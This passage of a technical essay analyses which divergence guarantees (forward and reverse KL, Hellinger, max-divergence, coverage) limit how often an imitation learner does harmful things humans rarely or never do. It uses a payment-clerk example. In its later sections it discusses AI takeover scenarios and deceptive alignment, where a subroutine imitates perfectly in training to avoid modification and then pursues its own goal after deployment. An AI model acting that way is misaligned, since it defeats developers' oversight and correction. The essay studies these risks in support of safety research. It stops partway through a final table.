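# Which divergence guarantees make a human imitator safe: coverage, support containment and likelihood-ratio bounds

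## What "it rarely does what no human would do" claims

Imitation learning methods teach a machine to copy how someone acts, using records of a person driving a car, flying a helicopter or writing text, for example. The machine gets no score for good behaviour. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains it to predict what the person did next in each recorded situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes this as the dominant approach when the learner has only logged records to work from, and adds that the same method, with a logarithmic penalty for poor predictions, is the basis of language modelling.

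Many people who worry about AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended find imitation reassuring, because they expect a machine that copies people to rarely do what no human would do. Whether that follows depends on what "copies" means. The standard measures of how close a copy is to the original differ most over actions that humans rarely or never take, which are the ones that matter for safety.

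The demonstrator, H, is the human or group of humans whose behaviour the system copies, and the imitator, P, is the learned system. H and P also denote the probability distributions over what each does. An event, A, is a set of actions or of whole histories, usually a bad one, and H(A) and P(A) are its probabilities under the demonstrator and the imitator.

When the demonstrator is a group, "no human would do it" means that no one in that group would do it. If one clerk in ten thousand would steal and the company picks a clerk at random for each decision, then H(theft) is 10⁻⁴, and theft is something a human would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the people in the group can be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

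The difference between an action and a history also matters. An action is one choice in one context, and a history is the whole record of contexts and choices over a day or a system's lifetime. Cohen and colleagues define events as sets of histories, such as the set after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Some bad events are visible only in the history. One payment to a new supplier is ordinary, but twenty in a row, each just under the limit for a second signature, look like embezzlement. Suppose a clerk would approve each payment with probability 0.5, independently. The clerk would then approve all twenty about one time in a million. An imitator that approves each with probability 0.9 would approve all twenty 12% of the time, although no single approval would look odd.

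### Three readings of the slogan

Take a company that trains a system on the decisions of its payment clerks. For each invoice a clerk can pay it, hold it for review, or redirect it, which means sending the money to an account that nobody has verified. Redirecting is the bad action. "It rarely does what no human would do" could then be any of these claims:

- *Never*: if H(A) = 0, then P(A) = 0.
- *Seldom*: if H(A) = 0, then P(A) is at most some small number ε.
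- *In proportion*: whatever is rare for humans stays about as rare. In its strict form, P(A) ≤ C·H(A) for every event A, with one constant C.

The strict form of *in proportion* implies *never*, since C times zero is zero, and *never* implies *seldom*. Neither converse holds. The table shows the most the imitator can redirect under each claim, with ε = 10⁻³ and C = 10.

| Claim | H(redirect) = 0 | H(redirect) = 10⁻⁹ | H(redirect) = 10⁻² |
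|---|---|---|---|
| *Never* | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| *Seldom* | 10⁻³ | no limit | no limit |
| *In proportion* | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹ |

Suppose the company handles a million invoices a year. If no clerk would ever redirect one, *seldom* still allows a thousand redirected invoices a year. If the clerks would redirect one invoice in a billion, or about one every thousand years, an imitator could redirect every invoice it saw without violating *never* or *seldom*, because both restrict only actions that humans have zero probability of taking. In ordinary speech, "no human would do that" surely covers the one-in-a-billion case too. *In proportion* also covers it, and limits the imitator to about one redirected invoice a century.

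In the last column, the clerks themselves redirect 10,000 invoices a year, so the imitator could redirect 100,000 and still satisfy *in proportion*. A guarantee of this kind gives little protection when the people it refers to often do the harmful thing themselves.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that ratios between probabilities matter as well as differences. In their view, an event that goes from a 1% chance to a 2% chance should worry us much less than one that goes from 10⁻⁹ to 1%, even though both rise by about one percentage point. In a world that people largely run, they keep the probability of most truly devastating events well below 1%, so a very low human probability is a hint that the event is terrible. Where the human probability is zero, there may be an arbitrarily good reason for it.

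### Measures of closeness

The support of a distribution is everything to which it gives positive probability. Saying that an imitator *never* does what no human would do means that its support lies inside the demonstrator's, which is called support containment. Coverage is the opposite requirement, that the imitator gives adequate probability to everything the demonstrator does.

The remaining measures quantify the gap between H and P. Suppose the clerks pay 50% of invoices, hold 49% and redirect 1%, while the imitator pays 50%, holds 40% and redirects 10%. All logarithms are natural.

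- Forward KL, written KL(H‖P), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the average running over human behaviour: the sum of H(x)·ln[H(x)/P(x)] over all outcomes x. Here it is 0 + 0.49·ln(0.49/0.40) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.076.
- Reverse KL, written KL(P‖H), averages over the imitator's behaviour instead: the sum of P(x)·ln[P(x)/H(x)]. Here it is 0 + 0.40·ln(0.40/0.49) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.01) = 0.149.
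- Total variation is the largest difference between P(A) and H(A) for any event A, which equals half the sum of |P(x) − H(x)|. Here it is 0.09.
- Squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√H(x) − √P(x))². Here it is 0.051, so the Hellinger distance itself is 0.23. It is symmetric in H and P.
- Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/H(x). The largest ratio here is 0.10/0.01 = 10, so the max-divergence is ln 10, or 2.30.

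Each KL divergence is an average over one of the two distributions. An outcome with probability zero under that distribution contributes nothing to the divergence. If an outcome has positive probability under that distribution but zero probability under the other, the divergence is infinite.

The *in proportion* guarantee is a bound on max-divergence. For any event A, the ratio P(A)/H(A) is a weighted average of the ratios for the outcomes in A, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The smallest constant C for which P(A) ≤ C·H(A) holds for every event is therefore the exponential of the max-divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves this for general probability spaces. Max-divergence also underlies differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing individuals. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization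 Theory* (2024) explains that an algorithm meets this standard at level ε if changing one person's record never moves its output distribution by a max-divergence of more than ε.

Now keep the imitator fixed and make the clerks more honest, moving the probability they no longer spend on redirecting over to holding.

| Measure | H(redirect) = 10⁻² | H(redirect) = 10⁻⁹ | H(redirect) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
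| Forward KL | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Reverse KL | 0.149 | 1.753 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.051 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Max-divergence | 2.30 | 18.42 | infinite |

In the last column, the imitator diverts a tenth of all payments and no clerk would ever divert one, yet forward KL is only 0.112. Forward KL averages over what humans do, so diverting has no term in its sum and affects it only by taking probability from the other two actions. Total variation and Hellinger distance are also nearly the same whether the human probability of diverting is one in a billion or zero, while reverse KL and max-divergence differ greatly between those two cases.

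An imitator can also make the opposite error and never do something that humans do. Suppose again that the clerks redirect 1% of invoices, and that an imitator copies them except that it never redirects, with its probabilities for the other two actions scaled up to sum to 1. Its forward KL is infinite, because it gives zero probability to an action humans take. Its reverse KL and its max-divergence are both −ln 0.99, about 0.01. Both are Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number called the order, which is 1 for reverse KL and infinity for max-divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës show that all orders give the same value when, as here, one distribution is the other with an event removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In general, the divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a bound on max-divergence is also a bound on reverse KL. They also show that squared Hellinger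 distance never exceeds the KL divergence. Because that distance is symmetric, a bound on KL in either direction also bounds it.

Papers use confusingly different names for the two directions of KL divergence. van Erven and Harremoës call KL(P‖Q) the divergence "of P from Q". In their 2022 paper on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues describe KL(imitator‖demonstrator) as running "from imitator to demonstrator", which attaches "from" to the other argument. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) writes the human expert first in both directions and distinguishes them by a subscript, so the order of the arguments doesn't reliably identify the direction either. It also uses the older terms M-projection for minimising forward KL and I-projection for minimising reverse KL. The safe way to tell the directions apart is to check whose behaviour the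 formula averages over. From here on, forward KL averages over the human and reverse KL averages over the imitator. Some authors also leave the factor of one half out of total variation, which doubles it, and some include a half in squared Hellinger distance.

Ordinary training reduces forward KL, KL(H‖P). Log loss is the average of −ln P(x) over human data, and with enough data it approaches the demonstrator's entropy plus forward KL. The entropy doesn't depend on the imitator, so minimising log loss also minimises forward KL. With finite data, theoretical guarantees are usually stated in Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues explain that Hellinger distance yields clean bounds even though log loss has no upper limit.

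Such guarantees usually rest on realizability, the assumption that the true demonstrator is one of the models the learner can represent. Foster and colleagues assume it for most of their results. Cohen and colleagues also assume it in the 2022 paper, but concede that it is unrealistic in many contexts because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. The assumption can fail, for instance, because most neural networks choose among actions with a softmax, a final step that gives every action positive probability. Such a network cannot represent a clerk who never redirects. Training can make redirecting arbitrarily unlikely, but not impossible.

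### Merging outcomes

All of these measures compare whole distributions, but a safety claim is usually about one event, A. The data-processing inequality connects the two. It implies that the divergence between two distributions cannot increase when we record only whether A occurred.

For reverse KL the proof takes a few lines. Within A, the imitator's probability of an outcome is P(A) times its probability given A, and likewise for the demonstrator. The part of the sum that comes from A therefore splits in two:

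Σ P(x)·ln[P(x)/H(x)] over x in A = P(A)·ln[P(A)/H(A)] + P(A)·KL(P given A ‖ H given A).

The last term is a KL divergence times a probability, so it cannot be negative. The outcomes outside A split the same way. Dropping both of the non-negative terms leaves

P(A)·ln[P(A)/H(A)] + P(not A)·ln[P(not A)/H(not A)] ≤ KL(P‖H).

Swapping H and P gives the version for forward KL. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) derive a more general form from the same splitting rule. van Erven and Harremoës prove the inequality for Rényi divergences of every order, including max-divergence. Ke and colleagues prove it for f-divergences, a broad class that includes both KL directions, total variation and squared Hellinger distance. They argue that the ratio of the two probabilities on a merged outcome is an average of the original ratios, and a convex function of an average is at most the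 average of the function's values.

In the clerk example, merging "pay" and "hold" lowers the reverse KL from 0.149 to 0.144. The difference comes from disagreement over when to pay or hold, which has no bearing on theft.

The inequality is most useful for turning a bound on the divergence into a bound on an event's probability. Suppose we know only that the reverse KL is at most 0.149 and that the clerks redirect 1% of invoices. The merged divergence is then also at most 0.149, and solving for P(A) shows that the imitator redirects at most about 10.2% of invoices. The true figure in the example is 10%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of actions, so it also applies when the outcomes are histories a million steps long and A is some catastrophe along the way. A small divergence over whole histories limits how much the imitator's probability of any event in them can differ from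 the human's. The run of twenty approvals shows that small gaps at each step don't guarantee a small gap overall.

### Who relies on the slogan

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said the main attraction of a "copycat" agent is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Arbital's *Against mimicry*, where the phrase appears, goes on to doubt that real systems come with any such guarantee. Developers of language models use a related idea when they train a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which is itself an imitator of human text. Cohen and colleagues summarize the aim of this penalty as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", and reported in 2024 that all the leading language models of the time used it. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter,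 2025) makes the boldest use of the idea, arguing that advanced imitation learners would very probably not cause human extinction.

People have proposed four ways to make an imitator safe. One is to match human behaviour as closely as possible overall, because, Cohen and Hutter argue, a machine that seized control of humanity would be easy to tell apart from any human. Ke and colleagues prefer an imitator that stays within what humans do, even if it leaves out some human behaviour. Quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring fraction of a human distribution instead of taking the single best action, are meant to bound the likelihood ratio, so that no event becomes more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was for people. Cohen and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, propose an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and hands the decision back to the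 human with the remaining probability.

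## The case for matching human behaviour closely

Close overall matching needs fewer new methods than the other three proposals, because ordinary training already aims at it. Cohen and Hutter published the safety case for it in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They address one specific fear, that an advanced system trained to imitate people would gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few humans who had it would accept extinction. Doing both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

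Reinforcement learning trains an agent to be as competent as possible, and Cohen and Hutter accept that a sufficiently competent long-term planner trained this way could well cause human extinction. Optimising an imitator harder makes it more difficult to tell apart from a person, and a truly indistinguishable imitator would be about as safe as a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation must carefully justify every step of the scenario.

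The absence of takeovers from history is weak evidence of what people would do with a realistic chance of total control, because nobody has ever had one. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, and "very few" still allows for some exceptions.

"Easy to tell apart" is also ambiguous, because a machine seizing control of humanity would be easy to recognise as not behaving like a person, but an imitator that rarely does this would be hard to detect. Suppose an imitator would seize control in one lifetime out of a thousand and act exactly like a person in the other 999. A judge who saw one lifetime picked at random would almost always see nothing wrong. Cohen and Hutter's argument is convincing against an imitator that usually takes over, but applying it to one that rarely does requires a number for how closely the trained imitator matches the human.

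### What log loss rewards

Cohen's 2019 online post *Just Imitate Humans?* defended the idea. Cohen proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what they see and type, and learning the group's policy (its rule for choosing actions). The learner would pick the most probable policy from a set that includes the true one. Developers would then freeze that policy and run many fast copies of it, perhaps enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

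Arbital's essay against mimicry questioned what mimicry means for a machine that cannot match every human ability. Cohen replied that ordinary sequence prediction already gives it a meaning, since its objective is to minimise forward KL. Cohen also conceded that the imitator could fail if it had too few samples or approximated ideal prediction badly.

At each recorded step, the imitator's log loss is 0.69 if it gave the person's action a probability of 50%, 4.6 if it gave it 1%, and infinite if it gave it zero. This protects developers well against omissions, because the loss is very high when the imitator leaves out anything that people do.

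An imitator can occasionally do something that people never do with very little increase in its log loss. If the clerks never divert an invoice payment and an otherwise perfect imitator diverts each one with probability ε, its log loss rises by only −ln(1−ε) per invoice, or roughly ε when ε is small. Diverting one payment in a thousand therefore adds about 0.001 nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural. The training data contain only what the clerks did, so the loss is never evaluated on a diverted payment.

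In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argues that the data would eliminate dangerous hypotheses quickly. For example, a learner might consider the hypothesis that the recorded person is a superhuman planner who would take over the world for some goal, then reject it when the person doesn't take over the world. This argument works for hypotheses that predict a takeover within the recorded period. However, the data would only slowly eliminate a hypothesis that matches the person exactly except for a small chance ε of disaster at each step, because each ordinary action multiplies its weight relative to the truth by 1−ε. If ε is one in a million, the hypothesis keeps about 37% of its relative weight after a million observations.

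### What a million trajectories buy

Foster and colleagues put a number on how close log-loss training gets. Let Π be a finite set of policies that the learner can represent, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of recorded trajectories, where a trajectory is a whole history from start to finish. Suppose the true demonstrator is in Π. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

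D_H² ≤ 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where D_H is the Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole trajectories. They define squared Hellinger distance without the factor of one half, as in the clerk example, so the formula needs no conversion.

The proof starts with a wrong policy P at squared distance D² from the demonstrator. Maximum likelihood can select P only if P makes the recorded data at least as likely as the demonstrator's policy does.

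1. For one trajectory, consider the square root of the likelihood ratio P/H. Its average over human behaviour is the sum of √(H·P), and expanding the square in the definition of Hellinger distance shows that this sum equals 1 − D²/2.
2. For n independent trajectories, multiply these square roots together. The average of the product is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).
3. The wrong policy wins only if the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with probability no greater than its average, so the policy wins with probability at most e^(−nD²/2).
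4. If D² exceeds 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n, that probability is below δ/|Π|. Adding up over all the policies in Π gives at most δ.

The square root allows the proof to work even when log loss is unbounded. Foster and colleagues note that earlier guarantees stated in KL divergence had to assume a minimum probability for every action. The proof also treats each trajectory as one draw, so trajectory length affects the bound only through the size of Π.

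To get from the distance to a particular event, record only whether A occurred. By the data-processing inequality, (√P(A) − √H(A))² is at most D_H², and therefore

P(A) ≤ (√H(A) + D_H)².

Suppose n is a million and ln(|Π|/δ) is 100, as it is with roughly 10³⁷ policies and a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. Then D_H² is at most 0.0002, and D_H is at most about 0.014. If no human would ever cause A, the imitator causes it in at most one in 5,000 trajectories.

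These numbers are optimistic. If Π contains every possible setting of a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln|Π| is about 11 billion, and the formula gives no information until the data include more than 11 billion trajectories. Counting every setting surely exaggerates the difficulty, since many settings behave almost identically. Foster and colleagues prove a version for infinite classes that counts only policies that differ noticeably. For certain linear policies with d parameters, the squared distance then falls roughly as d/n. If the demonstrator is not in Π, the bound has a further error term that more data does not remove.

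### Events that no human would cause

Forward KL gives a similar limit. Suppose the forward KL over whole histories is at most K, and H(A) = 0. After merging the outcomes into "A" and "not A", only the second contributes to the sum, because humans never produce the first. What remains is ln[1/(1−P(A))] ≤ K, which rearranges to

P(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−K).

For small K the right-hand side is almost exactly K.

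No better bound is possible from forward KL alone. An imitator could copy the demonstrator with probability e^(−K) and otherwise do something in A. Every history that a human might produce is then e^K times as likely under the demonstrator as under the imitator, so the forward KL is exactly K, and P(A) is exactly 1 − e^(−K). The forward KL is the same whether the imitator's other behaviour is harmless nonsense or stealing a fortune, provided no human would do either.

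With K = 0.001, this imitator causes A about once in a thousand histories. If humans cause A with probability 10⁻⁹ instead of zero, the same construction still has a forward KL of at most 0.001, because no history is more than e^0.001 times as likely under the demonstrator as under the imitator. The imitator is then about a million times more likely than humans to cause A, yet it would have an excellent score on almost any measure of average fit.

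The next table gives the largest P(A) compatible with each guarantee, with the increase over the human probability in brackets. The Hellinger column uses the formula above with D_H² = 0.0002.

| H(A) | Hellinger guarantee | Forward KL of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ (200,000 times) | 1.0 × 10⁻³ (1,000,000 times) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ (230 times) | 1.0 × 10⁻³ (1,000 times) |
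| 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ (5.8 times) | 1.4 × 10⁻³ (14 times) |
| 10⁻² | 1.3 × 10⁻² (1.3 times) | 1.5 × 10⁻² (1.5 times) |

Both guarantees are additive, meaning that the imitator's probability of an event is at most the human probability plus an allowance. This is enough for *seldom*, with the allowance as ε. It is not enough for *never*, because an event with human probability zero can still have a positive probability under the imitator. It is also not enough for *in proportion*, because the ratio of the imitator's probability to the human probability can grow without limit as the human probability approaches zero.

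Close matching does better in the last row, where clerks redirect 1% of invoices. A forward KL of 0.001 limits the imitator to redirecting about 1.5%, while a likelihood-ratio bound with C = 10 would let it redirect 10%. A close overall fit can therefore be the tighter guarantee for harms that people cause fairly often.

### Coverage, and why it limits the wrong ratio

Language model developers have their own reason to care about rare human behaviour. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. If the model gives a good but unusual answer far too little probability, the N responses will probably not include it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this failure with the coverage profile. The profile at level N is the probability that a response drawn from the training data is at least N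 times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. If people wrote the data, this condition is H/P ≥ N. They prove that a low profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

The coverage profile is closely related to cross-entropy, or expected log loss. Forward KL, the part of cross-entropy that depends on the imitator, is the mean of ln(H/P), and the coverage profile describes the upper tail of ln(H/P). Chen and colleagues show that the profile at level N is at most the forward KL divided by ln(N/e). If the forward KL is 0.1, for example, at most 2.8% of human responses are a hundred or more times less likely under the imitator than under the human.

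A poor forward KL doesn't imply poor coverage. If clerks redirect 1% of the time and their imitator never does, the forward KL is infinite, but the coverage profile is only 1% at every level above about 1. Chen and colleagues use a biased coin to show how easily this happens. If heads is rare and a sample contains none, the best-fitting model gives heads zero probability. The expected forward KL is therefore infinite, while the coverage profile still shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the sample size. They also prove that, for general model classes, coverage can improve faster with more data than cross-entropy does.

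Their experiments also support this. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, forward KL fell throughout training, but the coverage profile got worse in the second half. The data mixed two kinds of graph, and the model improved on the more common kind at the expense of the other. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than forward KL did.

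None of this limits the probability of catastrophe, because safety depends on P/H rather than H/P. If H/P never exceeds N, then P(A) is at least H(A)/N for every event A. This is a lower bound on the imitator's probabilities, and safety requires an upper bound. For example, an imitator could copy the demonstrator half the time and cause a disaster the other half. No action would be more than twice as likely under the demonstrator as under this imitator, so its coverage profile would be zero at every level above 2. It would be a good starting point for best-of-N sampling on human tasks, but it would be extremely dangerous to deploy.

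### When a small error is small enough

Defenders of close matching can reply that the error does not need to be zero. One argument is that an imitator whose permitted error all falls on disastrous actions is a worst case, and a real network's errors might be more like typing mistakes. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argues that modelling a person as completely apathetic to human life would be a very extreme inaccuracy, and that small to moderate errors about values "don't seem world-ending". This is plausible, but it is a claim about what kinds of errors networks make, which no divergence measures, so it needs separate support.

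Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that imitators would cause extinction. Most of these arguments involve a goal-seeking subroutine that takes control of the imitator's behaviour, which would be a reason to expect the leftover probability to lead to disaster. Three of the six illustrate the dispute.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested that a learner might settle on "achieve this goal optimally" because it is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever planned optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure, so human data would count against that explanation. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a commenter replying to Cohen called a similar point a very good argument, but worried that a neural network might discover planning before it learns the limits on how people plan, and be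 dangerous in between. That seems a good reason not to deploy a half-trained imitator, but a weaker objection to a well-trained one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, observed that anything able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability leads to action. A subroutine might compute which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured. But the computers will be manufactured only if another part of the system sends those emails, and the system can predict the person without sending them.

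The hardest case for a guarantee based on fit is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction for imitators, a subroutine with its own goal imitates perfectly during training to avoid being changed, then pursues that goal after deployment. Log loss on the training data would be very low. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a subroutine has little reason to believe in a world that outlasts the current computation. They also argue that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating, which is so trivial that training should tend to replace the subroutine with something simpler. They admit that this second argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

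The Hellinger guarantee applies whatever is inside the network, but only if situations in deployment come from the same distribution as the training data. A deceptive subroutine would act on some difference between training and deployment, so the guarantee adds little protection against it. The defence against this threat rests on Cohen and Hutter's account of how networks learn.

Defenders can also make the error smaller, which works well when each failure does limited harm. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 4R·D_H², where R is the range of possible total reward over a trajectory. With D_H² = 0.0002 and at most $10,000 at stake per trajectory, the average loss is at most $8. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the shortfall can shrink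 more slowly, as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

For an irreversible harm, the number of times the imitator runs matters more. If it produces m trajectories, the chance of at least one catastrophe that no human would cause can be as high as about m·D_H². To keep that below a tolerance t, the Hellinger guarantee requires

n ≥ 2m·ln(|Π|/δ)/t.

With ln(|Π|/δ) still at 100 and a tolerance of one in a thousand, developers need 200,000 recorded human trajectories for every trajectory the machine will ever run. The true risk may be far lower than the guaranteed bound, but a developer relying on the guarantee alone could justify only a brief deployment. *Just Imitate Humans?*, by contrast, proposes very many copies running much faster than people.

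## The case for staying inside what humans do

Forward KL barely increases if the imitator rarely does something that no human does, but reverse KL, KL(P‖H), is infinite if the imitator has any chance of causing an event that no human would cause. Any finite reverse KL, however large, therefore guarantees the *never* claim, that P(A) = 0 whenever H(A) = 0.

The reverse KL is much smaller when an imitator only leaves out some human behaviour. Suppose that what people do falls into separate groups, and an imitator copies one group perfectly and ignores the others. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves that the reverse KL is then exactly −ln π, where π is that group's share of all human behaviour. This gives 0.69 nats for an imitator that copies half of human behaviour and 4.6 nats for one that copies a hundredth.

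Researchers call forward KL mode-covering because a limited model trained with it spreads out to cover all the modes, or peaks, of the demonstrator's distribution. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because a limited model trained with it settles on one or a few. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives "inclusive" and "exclusive" as alternative names. The distinction matters only when the model cannot match the demonstrator. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) points out that when the model can match the demonstrator, every divergence has the same best solution.

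### The driver and the tree

Ke and colleagues made the safety argument for reverse KL in 2019. In their example, people steer around a tree, going left half the time and right the other half. The learner's steering follows a bell curve of fixed width, so training can only move its centre.

Some recorded drivers steer left around a tree and others steer right. If the imitator's distribution over steering angles has a fixed width, log loss depends on the squared distance between its centre and each recorded angle, so forward KL is lowest when the centre is the average angle. The average of left and right is straight ahead, so the car frequently hits the tree. Minimising reverse KL gives a car that always passes on the left or always on the right. Ke and colleagues argue that this is a predictable and safe way to fail, because people have already demonstrated the route.

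Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with a half-and-half mixture of the two and averages the two KL divergences. It never exceeds ln 2, because the mixture gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it. It therefore stays finite even when the imitator leaves out something humans do or does something they never do. Minimising it can produce either kind of driver, depending on the task, the demonstrations and where training starts.

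The example works only if people have a very small but nonzero chance of steering into the tree. A bell curve gives some probability to every steering angle, so if people had exactly zero probability of hitting the tree, every available policy would have infinite reverse KL.

The first experiment avoids this problem. It is a one-step choice between actions a, b and c. The expert picks a or b with equal probability and never picks c, which corresponds to hitting the tree. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or follow a mixed policy that picks a 28% of the time, b 28% and c 44%. These are the exact divergences:

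| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| Mixed, with c 44% of the time | 0.580 | 0.184 | infinite |

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence are both lower for the mixed policy, which crashes 44% of the time. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence would be lower at any crash rate below 50%, and its forward KL would be lower at any crash rate, as long as it sometimes picks a and sometimes picks b.

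Ke and colleagues then used a nine-square grid with an undesirable centre, where the expert takes more than one route and the learner sometimes slips at random as it moves. They enumerated every policy and computed the exact divergences. The policy with the lowest reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while those with the lowest forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence interpolated between routes. Training from samples gave the same pattern in both environments.

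Their larger tests, on simulated robots, compared reverse KL with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which minimises Jensen–Shannon divergence. Reverse KL earned more reward on three of the six robots and about the same on the others. Both methods kept getting stuck, so the researchers mixed 20% of the true reward into the training signal. The demonstrations came from a trained machine with only one way of doing each task, so the tests provide no evidence about whether reverse KL avoids dangerous compromises between different human habits.

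### How later work used the argument

In adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, and the imitator learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that AIRL, a successful method in this family, minimises reverse KL. They then asked whether the direction of the divergence explained why AIRL did so much better than behaviour cloning.

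To test whether mode-seeking is better, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a version of AIRL that minimises forward KL and compared it with behaviour cloning and standard AIRL on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations of a four-legged robot walking, behaviour cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and the forward version 6,607, so changing the direction of the KL divergence made little difference. They attributed the improvement over behaviour cloning to matching the situations the expert gets into as well as its actions in them. They concluded that their results neither supported nor refuted the idea that mode-seeking is better, and that a proper test would need experts with several distinct ways of acting.

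Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the safety argument. Arenz and Neumann chose reverse KL for their method because they say minimizing forward KL can lead an imitator to put most of its probability where no expert has been, which may be dangerous. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) also chose reverse KL in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, citing Ke and colleagues. They add that reverse KL compares the learner with the expert in the situations the learner reaches.

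A racing example from Ke and colleagues shows why that matters. A learner leaves the track immediately, then does exactly what the expert would do if stranded there. A method that measures only agreement with the expert in the places the learner visits would give it an almost perfect score. But reverse KL over whole histories would be very high, because the expert never leaves the track.

Language models are ordinarily trained by minimising forward KL. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reverse KL can suit a developer who wants to copy some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others. However, the learner must then generate its own answers during training. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* attributes models' ability to write valid new sentences to the broad support that forward KL produces, so restricting support would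 remove something developers want.

Some recent systems use both directions of KL divergence. *UOPD* (2026) trains a student agent to copy a teacher, using reverse KL on the student's own actions and forward KL on the teacher's corrections. This is easier with an artificial teacher because the developer can read off the probability it gives to any action, which nobody can do with a person. Whether human data can establish a bound on reverse KL is a separate problem.

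### Events that humans rarely cause

Now suppose that a developer does know that the reverse KL over whole histories is at most K. The *never* claim covers events with H(A) = 0. For an event that people cause very rarely, write p for P(A) and h for H(A), and start from the inequality for merged outcomes:

p·ln(p/h) + (1−p)·ln[(1−p)/(1−h)] ≤ K.

1. Separate the logarithms. The left-hand side becomes p·ln(1/h) + (1−p)·ln[1/(1−h)] − B(p), where B(p) = −p·ln p − (1−p)·ln(1−p) is the binary entropy of p.
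2. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true.
3. The binary entropy is at most ln 2, its value when p is one half. Therefore p·ln(1/h) ≤ K + ln 2.

Dividing by ln(1/h) gives

P(A) ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/H(A)).

The same bound also follows from the Donsker–Varadhan form of KL divergence, which Chang and colleagues quote. For any function f, the imitator's average of f is at most K plus the logarithm of the human average of e^f. Probability theorists call this the entropy inequality. If f is ln(1/h) on A and zero elsewhere, the human average of e^f is h·(1/h) + (1−h), which is less than 2, and this gives the bound. *Hydrodynamic limits for long-range asymmetric interacting particle systems* (2018) uses the entropy inequality to limit how many particles can gather in a region.

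If K = 1 and H(A) = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives 1.693/20.72, or about 8%. Solving the original two-outcome inequality exactly gives 5.9%. Reverse KL alone can't give a tighter bound, because an imitator could reach 5.9% by acting like a person who causes A in 5.9% of histories and like a person who doesn't in the rest. If each history is one invoice and A is redirecting its payment, a company with a million invoices a year could lose 59,000 payments a year, while its human clerks would redirect about one every thousand years.

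The table gives the largest possible P(A), using exact calculations. The forward KL column repeats the earlier figures for comparison.

| H(A) | Forward KL of 0.001 | Reverse KL of 0.001 | Reverse KL of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.059 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.095 |
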